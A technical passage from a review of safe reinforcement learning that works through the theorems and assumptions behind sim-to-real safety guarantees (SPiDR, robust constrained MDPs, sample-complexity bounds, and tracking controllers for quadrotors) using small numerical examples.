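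The theorem also assumes that training has solved the problem, but its proof uses only the fact that the policy meets the penalised budget, so the guarantee also covers a policy that earns mediocre reward. If the policy exceeds that budget by 0.2, the guarantee weakens to C(π) ≤ d + 0.2. Solvers don't always meet their budgets. When As and colleagues tried a simulated budget of 0 as a simpler alternative to the penalty, their solver failed to find a policy that met it.

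Their alternative, tightening the budget, amounts to applying the same penalty in every state. If W is at most w everywhere, the added term is at most γLw/(1 − γ), and the designer can subtract that amount from d. In the example, this amount is 0.9 × 10 × 0.1/0.1 = 9, more than the entire budget, although the true added term is 0.9. The uniform penalty penalizes the robot even in the aisle and the bay, where the simulators are exactly right.

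### A factor of 1/(1 − γ)

The right coefficient for the penalty depends on how an implementation weights the steps. The lemma by As and colleagues correctly uses γL/(1 − γ), not γL, because it averages over a normalised occupancy measure, a probability distribution over states and actions that gives step t a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ. These weights add up to 1, while those in an ordinary discounted sum add up to 1/(1 − γ), so an implementation that uses the ordinary sum needs γL instead.

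However, the cost in a CMDP is an ordinary discounted sum, so the correct penalty per step is γL·W. Yu and colleagues use the unnormalised measure, so their penalty has no extra factor. Using the larger coefficient in an ordinary sum makes the penalty 10 times too big at γ = 0.9 and 100 times too big at γ = 0.99. In the example, the first-step penalty becomes 9 and the penalised costs rise to 14.4 and 13.5, so neither action meets a budget of 5.4.

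This mistake cannot make an unsafe policy pass, because a larger penalty is only more cautious, but it can leave the problem with no solution. It does not affect SPiDR's experiments, because the algorithm never computes this coefficient.

### What the algorithm computes instead

Nobody can compute the penalty in the theorem, since both L and W depend on the real dynamics. SPiDR replaces it with λ·υ(s, a), where υ measures how much the simulators disagree about the next state and λ is a fixed number that the engineer chooses. (It is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier λ.)

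The algorithm runs the policy in many randomized simulators during training, as usual. At each step, it also passes the current state and action to n other randomized simulators and draws a next state from each. It sums the variance of each state coordinate across these n predictions to get υ. It records c + λυ as the cost of the step and passes the finished runs to any CMDP solver.

Suppose the warehouse robot brakes hard, and five simulators with different floors predict that it will next move 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38 millimetres. The variance is 8 square millimetres. When the robot rolls along steadily, the predictions almost coincide and υ is close to 0. The penalty therefore discourages hard braking and has little effect on steady driving. As and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated task in which a cart swings up a pole and balances it. Disagreement generally grew with the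 force of the push on the cart, and for any push it was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference determines which way it falls.

Disagreement among simulators can be small even when all of them differ from reality, for example because they all leave out the same slope in the warehouse floor. As and colleagues describe υ as an effective proxy especially when the real environment is close to the simulated ones, and in their conference presentation they call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic".

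In the paper's three-state example, υ reflects the randomness of the outcome, not the error the simulators share. The simulators are identical, but υ is not 0 because each one draws its next state at random. With many draws, υ at the start is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for a₁ and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a₂.

Whether the resulting policy is safe then depends entirely on λ. At λ = 1, a policy that takes a₁ 73% of the time meets the penalised constraint, and its real cost is about 6.06. At λ = 3.6, the penalty on a₂ is exactly the 0.9 that the lemma requires, and only a₂ meets the constraint. Above 3.6, no policy does. Only λ = 3.6 therefore yields the safe policy, and nothing in the simulators identifies that value. The example is extreme because the safe policy has no slack in reality. With more slack, a range of values would work.

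### When disagreement does limit the gap

As and colleagues offer some theoretical support for υ in their Theorem C.8, which rests on three assumptions.

The main assumption is that the real dynamics p* are close to the randomized average p̄, the distribution of next states when the simulator itself is drawn at random. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from p̄, which is the average of ln(p*(s′)/p̄(s′)) over real next states s′, must be at most ρ. Each individual simulator must also be within ρ of p̄. All states must lie in a region of finite diameter D, and the predictions' average distance from their own mean must be at least some h > 0 at every state and action.

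Then, with high probability, for any given state and action,

max W_ξ ≤ (2/h)·υ + (4D/3 + 2h)·ρ + sampling error

The proof bounds the distance between the simulated and the real next state by the sum of their distances from the mean of the n predictions. The simulators show how far simulated states tend to lie from this mean, and if the real dynamics are close to p̄, real states cannot lie much further from it on average.

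The proof needs the minimum spread h to bound W, which is a distance, in terms of υ, which is a variance. If all the disagreements halve, υ falls to a quarter. Any distance x that is at least h satisfies x ≤ x²/h, and the proof uses this inequality to get the bound, with its coefficient 2/h. The minimum spread also keeps υ at or above h², so a large enough λ can cover the constant terms too. A suitable λ therefore exists, but calculating it requires L and ρ.

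In a warehouse 20 metres across, with ρ = 0.01, the term 4Dρ/3 is about 27 centimetres. The bound on W cannot fall below that at any step, however many simulators the engineer uses. This is far larger than the third of a millimetre that already caused problems in the earlier calculation.

The sampling error is worse, because its leading part grows roughly with D·√(S/n), where S is the number of states, which the theorem treats as finite, and n is the number of predictions. With 1,000 states, 8 predictions and 95% confidence, this part is about 32 times D, although W can never exceed D. Reducing it to D would take about 37,000 predictions at every step. As and colleagues found that 8 were enough to stay within budget on the three simulated tasks where they varied the number. They present the theorem as intuition for υ, which is the right way to read it, because it gives a reason to penalise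 disagreement but no usable value for the penalty.

Someone judging a claim based on SPiDR can sort its assumptions by what simulated data can establish:

| Assumption | Can simulated data check it? |
|---|---|
| Each simulator is close to the randomized average | Yes |
| The real dynamics are close to the randomized average | No |
| The states are bounded | Partly; it also depends on the real machine and its surroundings |
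| The predictions have a minimum spread | Yes |
| The real cost function V* has a known Lipschitz constant | No |
| Some policy meets the penalised constraint, and training found one | Yes, by measuring its penalised cost |

The most important assumption, that the real dynamics are close to the simulated ones, is stricter than it sounds. The divergence is infinite if reality can produce a next state that no simulator in the range can produce, such as a sideways hop caused by a bump in the floor. It is also infinite if each simulator is deterministic given its parameters and those parameters vary continuously, because each simulator then puts all its probability on a single point that has zero probability under the average. Adding random noise to the simulated motion avoids this. As and colleagues reasonably argue that engineers choose the randomized range from knowledge of the real system,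 but the evidence for the assumption is then that knowledge, not the simulators' output.

The assumption of a minimum spread is easy to check and often false. A parked robot stays where it is in every simulator, so the spread is 0. The spread is also 0 in the aisle and the bay of the three-state example. A spread of 0 does no harm where the simulators are correct, as they are in the aisle and the bay.

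As and colleagues also tested the inequality they need more directly. On six tasks, they used a second simulator in place of reality so they could measure both sides. The total penalty λυ was larger than the difference in cost between the two environments on all six, though only barely on a task with a walking humanoid. For a simulated race car, the training simulators all left out tyre forces, so they shared an error, but SPiDR still kept to the budget. This is encouraging evidence that υ can work beyond the conditions of the theorem, although the researchers designed the gaps between environments and selected λ themselves.

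Tangri and Calliess object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy in its actual environment. The objection is fair. Every policy that meets the penalised constraint is safe if the assumptions hold, but the procedure does not reveal when they fail.

### Safety under a whole set of dynamics

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) tried to carry safety across without computing a penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, they train a "guide" in a controlled environment that has costs but no task reward. The guide then helps a second policy, the "student", learn the real task safely. Their theorem states that any policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the real one.

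The theorem assumes that the safety-relevant dynamics are the same in the controlled environment and the real one. The real environment may contain extra information, such as the position of a goal, as long as removing it never changes the expected cost of any action under any policy. The budget in the controlled environment must also be no higher than the real one. Under these conditions, a policy has the same expected cost in both environments. The assumption rules out a sim-to-real gap in anything that affects safety, so the theorem does not apply to the three-state example, where a₁ has a cost of 5.4 in one environment and 6.3 in the other.

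Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop this requirement. They allow the real dynamics to be any member of a set U that is unknown during training and need not contain the training dynamics. They assume that both environments have the same actions and that U is bounded, meaning that no two of its members are more than some fixed distance apart. They also assume that task-specific information can be removed without losing anything relevant to cost or making the set unbounded.

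They prove that, for some number δ, any policy that is safe in the training environment under every dynamics within δ of the training dynamics is also safe in the real environment under every dynamics in U. The training budget must again be no higher than the real one. Their constraint must hold from every starting state, which is stricter than SPiDR's constraint on the average over starting states.

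In the proof, δ is the largest distance between the training dynamics and any member of U, after removing the task-specific information. A ball of that radius contains all the possible real dynamics, so a policy that is safe throughout the ball is safe in reality. This is correct, but the engineer knows neither U nor the true δ, so choosing the radius is the hard part. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that if δ is too large, there may be no policy that is safe throughout the ball.

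The three-state example shows how this can happen. If the distance between two dynamics is the largest Wasserstein distance at any state and action, and we consider only runs that begin at the start position, reality is within δ = 0.1 of the simulators. But the ball also contains dynamics in which the robot slips out of the parking bay into the aisle with probability 0.1 at every step. Under the worst of these, a₂ has a cost of about 7.1, so no policy stays within a budget of 5.4 for all dynamics in the ball. SPiDR's ideal penalty keeps a₂ available because it adds cost only where errors occur. Computing this penalty requires W at every state and action, whereas the method of Zubia and colleagues requires a single number.

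In practice they make the guide robust during training by disturbing its actions, either with random noise or with an adversary that tries to raise the cost, or by rewarding it for varied behaviour. More disturbance should correspond to a larger δ, but they note that a formula connecting the two exists only in special cases, and they rely on experiments instead.

Those experiments used a small simulated robot on three navigation tasks and varied its mass and friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times their training values, in 64 combinations. On the simplest task, with a budget of 5, a guide trained without noise had an expected cost of 805 in the worst combination. With a noise weight of 0.29, it was 3.2. On the most crowded task, however, the worst cost was 859 with the same noise weight and 537 without noise. Only two of the eighteen guides trained with random noise had a worst cost within the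 budget. Zubia and colleagues warn that each figure comes from a single batch of guides, so the results cannot be used to rank the noise levels, but they do show that adding noise does not reliably produce the robustness that the theorem requires.

The theorem also covers only the guide. The student learns in the real environment and controls the robot until a cost occurs. The guide then takes over for the rest of the episode. In one transfer to a heavier robot on a more slippery floor, training with a robust guide was almost entirely safe from the start. In other cases, a guide that stayed safe on its training task when the dynamics changed gave its student little protection. Zubia and colleagues note that a guide that behaves like the parked robot is often safe under all the dynamics in U, but a student can learn little from it.

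## Why the guarantee stops short of reward

SPiDR's safety theorem holds for any penalty that is large enough, even one so large that the robot hardly does its job. The theorem does not cover the lost reward, which also depends on the particular reward and cost functions, according to As and colleagues. Any penalty rules out some policies, so the agent may avoid places that are safe and rewarding in reality but uncertain in simulation. For instance, the warehouse robot may give up its quickest route because the simulators' predictions differ for the floor there.

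### One policy against all the others

To prove that a policy is safe, it is enough to show that an upper bound on its true cost is within the budget. The proof holds even if the bound is far above the true cost.

Proving J(π) ≥ B − ε also requires a guaranteed upper bound on B, the highest reward that any safe policy could achieve in reality. The policy that achieves B is unknown, and training may have rejected it. The proof therefore has to cover the real reward and real cost of every policy, including those that are never run.

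Pessimism overstates costs, which makes it more certain that a policy that passes is safe but hurts reward by disqualifying good policies. The parked robot passes no matter how large the penalty is, as long as the simulators all predict that a robot without power stays put.

A fixed lower limit on reward needs no comparison with B, and the lemma behind SPiDR supplies one.

### A floor under the reward

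The proof of the transfer lemma limits the difference between real and simulated cost in both directions, and As and colleagues already assume that the expected future reward has a Lipschitz constant too, L_J. The same steps therefore give

real J(π) ≥ simulated J(π) − G(π)

G(π) = γL_J · E[ W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + … ]

where "simulated" means averaged over the randomized simulators, and Wₜ is again the distance between the simulated and the real next state. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 3.5 in simulation, L_J is 50 per metre, and the simulated position is off by 0.1 mm at every step. Then G is about 0.5, and the robot earns at least 3.0 in reality.

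For a policy that SPiDR has trained, the budget itself limits G. The policy's simulated cost and its total penalty together come to at most d, so the penalty alone is at most d. The reward gap uses the same distances W with L_J in place of L, the constant for cost. Hence

G(π) ≤ (L_J / L) · (d − simulated C(π))

If L_J = L and the budget is 1, the robot can lose at most 1 unit of reward in the transfer. So once L_J is known, the assumptions behind the safety theorem already imply a modest performance guarantee.

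The performance guarantee has the same weaknesses as the safety guarantee, since L_J and W depend on the real dynamics and a reward for reaching a marked spot jumps just as the cost of a shelf contact does. The jump can be smoothed in the same way, except that the smoothed reward must never be higher than the original. The floor also can't be higher than the simulated reward, and for the parked robot it is 0.

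### The shortfall from the best safe policy

Let π_B be a policy that earns B in reality within the budget, and let π_S be the solution of SPiDR's penalised problem. If π_B also meets the penalised budget, then π_S earns at least as much as π_B in simulation, because the solver could have chosen π_B. Applying the lemma once to each policy gives

real J(π_S) ≥ simulated J(π_S) − G(π_S)

≥ simulated J(π_B) − G(π_S)

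≥ B − G(π_B) − G(π_S)

The shortfall is at most two gap terms. An accurate simulator makes both small.

Often, though, π_B will not meet the penalised budget. The best safe policy tends to use its whole real budget, which leaves no room for a penalty. Suppose its penalised cost is d + h, and some cautious policy has a penalised cost of d − ζ, so that its slack is ζ. At the start of each run, toss a biased coin and follow the cautious policy with probability α, otherwise π_B. The penalised cost of this mixture is

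(1 − α)(d + h) + α(d − ζ) = d + h − α(h + ζ)

which equals d when α = h/(h + ζ). The mixture is therefore feasible, and it gives up at most that fraction of the difference in simulated reward between the two policies. The solution of the penalised problem does at least as well in simulation, so

shortfall ≤ G(π_B) + G(π_S) + h/(h + ζ) × (range of the reward)

SPiDR searches over policies that depend only on the current state, and with several different simulators such a policy cannot always reproduce the coin toss. The argument therefore requires a solver that can mix policies or use the history of the run, and As and colleagues say their results allow this extension.

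The lemma also bounds h. If π_B incurs a total penalty of P, then the simulated cost of π_B is at most d + P, and adding the penalty brings this to at most d + 2P. So h is at most 2P, and the whole shortfall shrinks to zero as the simulator becomes perfect, provided ζ stays above zero.

The bound is disappointing in the warehouse example. Suppose the best safe policy earns 3.5 in reality, both Lipschitz constants are 50, and the budget is 1. Suppose also that the simulator is exact when the robot is parked but off by 0.1 mm at every step when it moves.

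- The penalty P is about 0.5, so h is at most 1.
- The parked robot has a slack of 1, so the coin has to choose it at most half the time.
- The best safe policy earns at least 3.0 in simulation, so the mixture earns at least 1.5 there.
- After a gap term of 0.5, the trained robot earns at least 1.0 in reality.

That is less than a third of what the best safe policy earns. With an error of 0.3 mm, the same steps give a lower bound below zero, which the parked robot satisfies. A real robot would probably do much better than these worst cases, but a proof has to cover them.

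### Too small a penalty, or too large

The three-state example falls between these extremes. The agent had only a₁ and a₂ to choose from, so the safe policy had no slack, and any penalty above the right one left the problem without a solution.

Suppose the robot also has an action a₃ that always takes it to the parking bay, where reward and cost are 0. The simulators model a₃ exactly, so it has no penalty. As before, γ = 0.9, the budget is 5.4, the true gap for a₁ and a₂ is 0.1, and L = 10. An engineer who does not know the true gap assumes it is w and adds a penalty of 0.9 × 10 × w = 9w to a₁ and a₂.

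The penalised costs are then 5.4 + 9w for a₁, 4.5 + 9w for a₂ and 0 for a₃. For every w above 0, the solver's optimal policy takes a₁ as often as the budget allows and a₃ the rest of the time. It never takes a₂, which earns less simulated reward per unit of penalised cost than a₁.

| Assumed gap w | Share of runs that take a₁ | Simulated reward | Real cost, which equals real reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
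| 0 | 100% | 5.40 | 6.30 | Over budget by 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 4.98 | 5.82 | Over budget by 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 4.63 | 5.40 | Safe, no reward lost |
| 0.15 | 80% | 4.32 | 5.04 | Safe, 7% of the reward lost |
| 0.3 | 67% | 3.60 | 4.20 | Safe, 22% of the reward lost |

Reward equals cost in this example, so B equals the budget, 5.4, and the losses are relative to B. The mixing argument is exact here. At w = 0.3, the policy in the middle row, which is safe and earns B, has a penalised cost of 6.94. So h is 1.54, ζ is 5.4, and h/(h + ζ) is 22%.

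The solver reports a penalised cost of exactly 5.40 in every row, and nothing in the simulation distinguishes the policy that exceeds the budget by 0.90 from the one that wastes a fifth of the reward. If safety matters most, the engineer should err towards the bottom of the table. SPiDR's theorem supports that choice but doesn't indicate how far down the table the engineer has gone.

Even the right value of w can lose reward, because w measures only the size of the error, not its direction. Suppose the real chance of reaching the aisle were 0.1 *lower* than in the simulators for both actions. The true gap would still be 0.1, and the solver would still take a₁ in six runs out of seven. But a₁ would then incur a cost of only 4.5, so the robot could safely take it every time and earn 4.5. The penalised policy would earn 3.86, one-seventh less. This equals the lemma's lower bound, which is a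 simulated reward of 4.63 minus a gap term of 0.77.

An engineer who trusts w could also put a ceiling on B by solving an optimistic version of the problem, with the gap term added to the reward and the penalty subtracted from the cost. The best safe policy is feasible in this version, so its optimum is at least B. In the example, with w = 0.1, the ceiling is 6.3 and the floor is 3.86. The shortfall is therefore provably at most 2.44, although the real shortfall in the table is zero. A paper that reported both numbers would at least give readers a way to judge the lost reward.

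### What zero violation costs in samples

Reward would be harder to guarantee than safety even with a perfect simulator. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that can ask for a sampled next state from any state and action under the true dynamics. There is no sim-to-real gap, and the only error comes from having finitely many samples. They distinguish two goals:

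- Relaxed feasibility: reward within ε of the best, and a constraint violation of at most ε.
- Strict feasibility: reward within ε of the best, and no violation at all.

With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, relaxed feasibility takes SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. This is what the same problem takes with no constraint at all. Strict feasibility takes SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest slack that any policy has in the true environment. Demanding zero violation therefore multiplies the number of samples by about

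1 / ((1 − γ)²ζ²)

At γ = 0.9, the factor is 100 for ζ = 1 and 1 for ζ = 10. But with costs between 0 and 1, no policy's total can exceed 10, so every policy satisfies a constraint with a slack of 10. For the warehouse robot, with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 1, the parked policy has the largest slack, 1, and the factor is 10,000. In the three-state example, a₃ raises the real slack from 0 to 5.4, which lowers the factor from infinity to about 3.4.

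The factor has the same origin as the mixing argument. To be sure of zero violation, the learner has to tighten the budget by a margin Δ that covers its estimation error. This can lower the reward by about Δ/ζ of its range, which is up to 1/(1 − γ). To keep the loss below ε, Δ must be on the order of ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the learner has to estimate costs that precisely. At γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, this is ten times finer than the precision it needs for reward. Since the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the precision, the learner needs 100 times as many samples.

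Vaswani and colleagues construct problems in which a cost error of that size makes the best policy look infeasible, and they prove a matching lower bound for every algorithm. The bound is for the worst case, with γ close to 1 and small ε, so the factors above show how the difficulty scales but don't give the number of samples a particular robot needs.

Later work has found the same tradeoff in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces discounted totals with long-run averages per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner can sample any state on request, so the learner has to reach states by acting in episodes of H steps.

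| Setting | Small violation allowed | No violation | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, any state on request | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples | 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) |
| Long-run average, any state on request | SAK/ε² samples | SAK/(ε²ζ²) samples | 1/ζ² |
| Episodes of H steps, learned online | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes | H²/ζ² |

K grows with the time the process takes to settle into its long-run behaviour and with the lasting effect of where it starts. In all three cases, the extra factor is one over the square of the slack per step, which is (1 − γ)ζ in the discounted case, ζ in the average case and ζ/H in the episodic case. The factor is therefore large for strict budgets on rare events. For example, the Safety-Gymnasium budget of 25 over 1,000 steps leaves a slack of at most 0.025 per step, which makes the factor at least 1,600.

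"No violation" means different things in these two results. In Liu and colleagues' result, it applies to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. Their proof limits violations during learning but does not rule them out. Wei and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of policies, and the agent draws one at random at the start and follows it forever. The mixture meets the constraint on average over the draw, so a robot in a fleet may draw a policy that exceeds the limit for as long as it runs.

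SPiDR's penalty serves the same purpose as the margin Δ. More samples from the true dynamics shrink Δ and the lost reward with it, but more simulation doesn't shrink the penalty in SPiDR's theorem, because it doesn't bring the simulators closer to reality.

### When the worst cases disagree

One way to seek both guarantees without real data is to solve a robust CMDP while also maximising the worst-case reward over the designer's set of dynamics. If that set contains the real dynamics p*, the real reward is at least this worst-case reward.

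This floor can still be well below B. Suppose, in the three-state example, that the designer knows only that the chance of reaching the aisle is within 0.1 of its simulated value for a₁ and a₂. For a₁, the worst case is a chance of 0.7 for cost and 0.5 for reward. The real chance cannot be both, but a robust policy has to guard against each. The best robust policy takes a₁ in six runs out of seven and has a worst-case reward of 3.86, while B is 5.4 under the real dynamics.

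A robust CMDP is also hard to solve because the worst environment for reward may differ from the worst for cost. The Lagrangian method merges reward and cost into r − λc, but when the two environments differ, the merged total is not the policy's value in any single environment. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two possible dynamics. At one policy, a change that improves the objective in one environment worsens the constraint in the other by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, so the method stops there, although at γ = 0.9 the policy's combined objective is at least 1.7 worse than the best.

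They stopped adding the objective and the constraint together. Instead, they fixed a target for the objective, checked whether some policy could meet both the target and the constraint, and adjusted the target by bisection. Each update worked only on whichever of the two was further from being met. They presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a robust CMDP, and As and colleagues cited it as guaranteeing both safety and optimality.

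In an erratum, Kitamura and colleagues withdraw the guarantee, which was their main result. They had wrongly assumed in the proof that a certain minimum stays the same when averages of the options are also allowed. For example, suppose one player picks y = −1 or y = 1 to minimise xy, and an opponent then picks x between −1 and 1 to maximise it. The result is 1, but it drops to 0 if the first player may also pick the average, y = 0.

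*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gradient method can get stuck at a poor policy, so the limitation is not only in the proof. Its example is a robust problem with three states, two actions, two possible dynamics and no separate constraint. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always taking the other has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so a gradient method that starts there with small steps stays there.

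They also prove that finding a near-optimal policy in a robust CMDP is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every such problem in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-hard even when the dynamics may vary independently for each state and action, an assumption that makes robust problems without constraints tractable. Under this assumption, deciding whether any feasible policy exists is also NP-hard, but only when there are several costs. With a single cost, the designer can decide this by using dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost and comparing that cost with the budget.

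NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so the problem may still be easy for a particular warehouse. Kitamura and colleagues identify conditions under which gradient methods find near-optimal robust policies, for example when every policy has exactly one worst-case dynamics. But an efficient method that guarantees safety and near-optimal worst-case reward for any set of dynamics is very unlikely to exist.

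### Proving both with real data

Methods whose proofs about both safety and reward hold up tend to use data from the real environment. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of recordings and no further interaction. It first trains the policy to lower its cost, then fine-tunes it to raise its reward, with a Lagrange multiplier to penalize a return to unsafe behavior. The paper derives bounds on both the safety violation and the loss of reward, and uses them to calculate how much data is required.

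In both phases the policy has to stay close to the one that made the recordings, because the recordings contain little information about actions that nobody took. If the recorded robot always drove slowly, the best policy within the permitted distance is probably slow too, and it may fall far short of B. A limit on the violation is also weaker than a proof that there is none. The second phase assumes that the first has made the policy safe, which Yang and colleagues expect to hold in practice.

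Vignola and colleagues go further and let the robot learn in the real environment. They prove, with high probability, that its expected cost is within the budget in every learning episode, and that after finitely many episodes it has a near-optimal policy. The method works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies a model of the dynamics, perhaps from a simulator, with a known limit on its error.
2. The algorithm draws many possible dynamics that are consistent with this limit.
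3. Before each episode, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet a tightened budget in every one of the drawn dynamics and would also visit sufficiently uncertain states.
4. It runs the policy on the real system, updates the model, and trims the drawn dynamics to fit the new data.
5. When no policy that passes the safety test would visit enough uncertainty, it drops the demand for exploration and returns the best policy that passes.

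The stopping rule makes a proof about reward possible. When the algorithm stops, the model is accurate for every policy that passes the safety test, so the predicted rewards are close to the real ones and the algorithm can use them to compare the policies. Zero-shot methods have no equivalent rule, because they never learn how the rejected policies would have performed.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The noise must follow a normal distribution, the true dynamics must be smooth in a specific technical sense, and at least one policy must be safe, by some margin, under all dynamics that the initial error limit allows. The engineer has to know that limit in advance, because the robot must be safe in its first episode and data from early episodes would come too late.

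The numbers in the proof are also far from practical. The budget tightening grows with the square of the episode length. For 100 steps, a four-dimensional state, costs of up to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the tightening is two million times the distance between the true dynamics and the closest of the drawn ones. To keep the tightening below 1, that distance must be under 0.0000005. The number of draws needed to get that close grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. With an error limit of 2 in the proof's units and 95% confidence, the number of draws is at least 8,900 before accounting for the required closeness, which adds much more.

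Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of draws can be large, but report that far fewer work in practice. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method never violated its constraint and came close to the best reward. For a remote-controlled race car, whose observations had 45 dimensions, they replaced the model used in the proof with an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorems do not cover.

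Their "near-optimal" also means near-optimal only among policies that keep a margin below the budget and that the algorithm can reach from a safe starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose a fixed-wing drone can pass a mast safely on either side, but every policy in between would hit it. If the drone starts with a policy that goes left, the theorem compares its final reward only with other ways of going left, even if the route on the right is twice as fast.

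## Controllers and filters that act while the system runs

The policy is rarely the only software that steers a robot. A controller between the policy and the motors turns commands into forces, and a monitor may overrule commands that look dangerous. The guarantees discussed so far don't account for these components. Rabiei and colleagues prove that a policy stays safe if a controller follows its commands closely enough. Oh and colleagues prove that with a perfect monitor, the policy itself doesn't have to be safe.

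### Setting targets for a tracking controller

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to tilt to move sideways. Its tilt affects its position, but not the other way around. Rabiei and colleagues call such a system a cascade. The tilt and its rate of change form the inner state, while the position and velocity form the outer state.

The policy learns on a simplified model that leaves out the physics of tilting. At each step it chooses a thrust and a tilt angle, and the simulated drone takes that angle immediately. On the full system, the chosen angle is a target. A conventional tracking controller applies the turning force, and the drone reaches the angle with some delay. The tracking error eₜ is the expected distance between the target and the actual inner state, here the tilt angle, at step t.

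The proof makes six assumptions:

1. How the drone tilts depends only on its current inner state and the controller's output.
2. Whenever the actual tilt equals the target, the model and the full system give the same probabilities for the next position and velocity.
3. Both start from the same distribution of positions and velocities.
4. If two tilts differ by x, the distributions of the next position and velocity differ by at most L·x in total variation distance.
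5. The controller shrinks old errors by a fixed factor: eₜ ≤ α·eₜ₋₁ + β·(expected change in the target), with α below 1.
6. Over the whole run, the expected changes in the target add up to at most D.

The second assumption is the strongest. It requires the model to be exactly right about mass, thrust and wind, so that the delay in tilting is the only difference between the model and the real system.

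If training keeps the expected number of unsafe steps on the model to at most δ, then on the full system

P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

In the model, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing one step of the model with one step of the full system changes the probability of any event by at most L·eₜ, because the actual tilt is on average eₜ away from the target. Over the run, these changes add up to at most L(e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + …). The initial error contributes e₀(1 + α + α² + …) = e₀/(1 − α) to this sum of errors, and each later change in the target contributes β/(1 − α) times its size.

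The middle step of the published proof has a gap. It takes the worst case over all possible targets, including some far from the drone's actual tilt, where the tracking error does not limit the mismatch. Averaging instead over the targets that the policy sets, as above, repairs the proof without changing the theorem.

### What the bound is worth

Suppose δ = 0.01, L = 0.02, α = 0.8, e₀ = 0.1, β = 0.5 and D = 1. The loss in the transfer is then

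0.02 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.06

and the drone stays safe with probability at least 0.93. Stricter training would hardly help, since even δ = 0 gives only 0.94. A faster controller with α = 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.024 and raises the guarantee to 0.966. But if L is 0.5, the loss is 1.5 and the lower bound is −0.51, which every policy satisfies.

The bound also weakens over time. If the target moves by 0.01 per step on average, D reaches 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 1,000 steps, when the guarantee has dropped to 0.48. The guarantee reaches zero after about 1,960 steps. It is therefore stronger for a drone that seldom changes its tilt, and strongest for one that only hovers.

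A realistic L for a quadrotor is much larger than 0.02. At hovering thrust, a difference of x radians in tilt changes the horizontal speed by about 0.49x metres per second over a 0.05-second step. If gusts add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the speed at each step, L is about 0.2/σ. For σ = 0.01 metres per second, L is about 20, and keeping the loss to 0.06 with α = 0.8 requires e₀ + βD to stay below about 0.0006 radians, or 0.035 degrees, throughout the flight.

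Calmer air makes this worse because, when there is little noise, the total variation distance between even close predictions is large. Without any noise, no finite L exists.

### The quadrotor experiment

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated one-kilogram quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. It had to fly to the point (9, 9) without its horizontal position exceeding 9. The goal lies on the edge of the safe region, so any horizontal overshoot is a failure. They trained the policy on the simplified model with δ = 0.025, then ran it on the full simulation with different settings of the tracking controller.

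They varied the controller's natural frequency, which determines how fast it responds, from 2 to 12 radians per second, and its damping ratio, which determines how strongly it suppresses oscillation, from 0.2 to 1. They flew each combination from 100 different starting conditions. Failures occurred only when the frequency was at most 5 radians per second and the damping ratio was at most 0.6. Tracking error was also largest in this range.

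This supports the theorem's main idea, that better tracking preserves safety. It does not test the bound, because the researchers never calculated L, α, β or D. The quadrotor's equations also contain no noise, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to it. And a hundred flights are few for a tolerance of 0.025, since a combination that failed 2.5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing them all without a failure.

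### The matching theorem about reward

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2024), in *Transfer Learning for a Class of Cascade Dynamical Systems*, had already limited the change in reward for the same design. In slightly simplified form, the expected discounted reward on the full system differs from that on the model by at most

R·L / ((1 − γ)(1 − γα)) × (e₀ + βv/(1 − γ))

where R is the range of the reward at a single step and v is the most that the target may change per step on average. With γ = 0.99, R = 1, v = 0.01 and the other values as before, the two theorems give almost the same answer:

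| | Safety theorem, 2026 | Reward theorem, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Drop in the probability of staying safe over a fixed run | Change in expected discounted reward |
| Restriction on the targets | All changes together average at most D | Each change averages at most v |
| Limit for L = 0.02 | 0.06, out of a possible 1 | 5.8, out of a possible 100 |
| Limit for L = 0.5 | 1.5 (uninformative) | 144 (uninformative) |

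The results agree because both proofs limit the total variation distance between runs on the model and runs on the full system, which limits how much any probability or average can differ between the two. The safety proof therefore also implies that the average total reward over the run changes by at most 6% of its possible range, although the theorem is only about safety.

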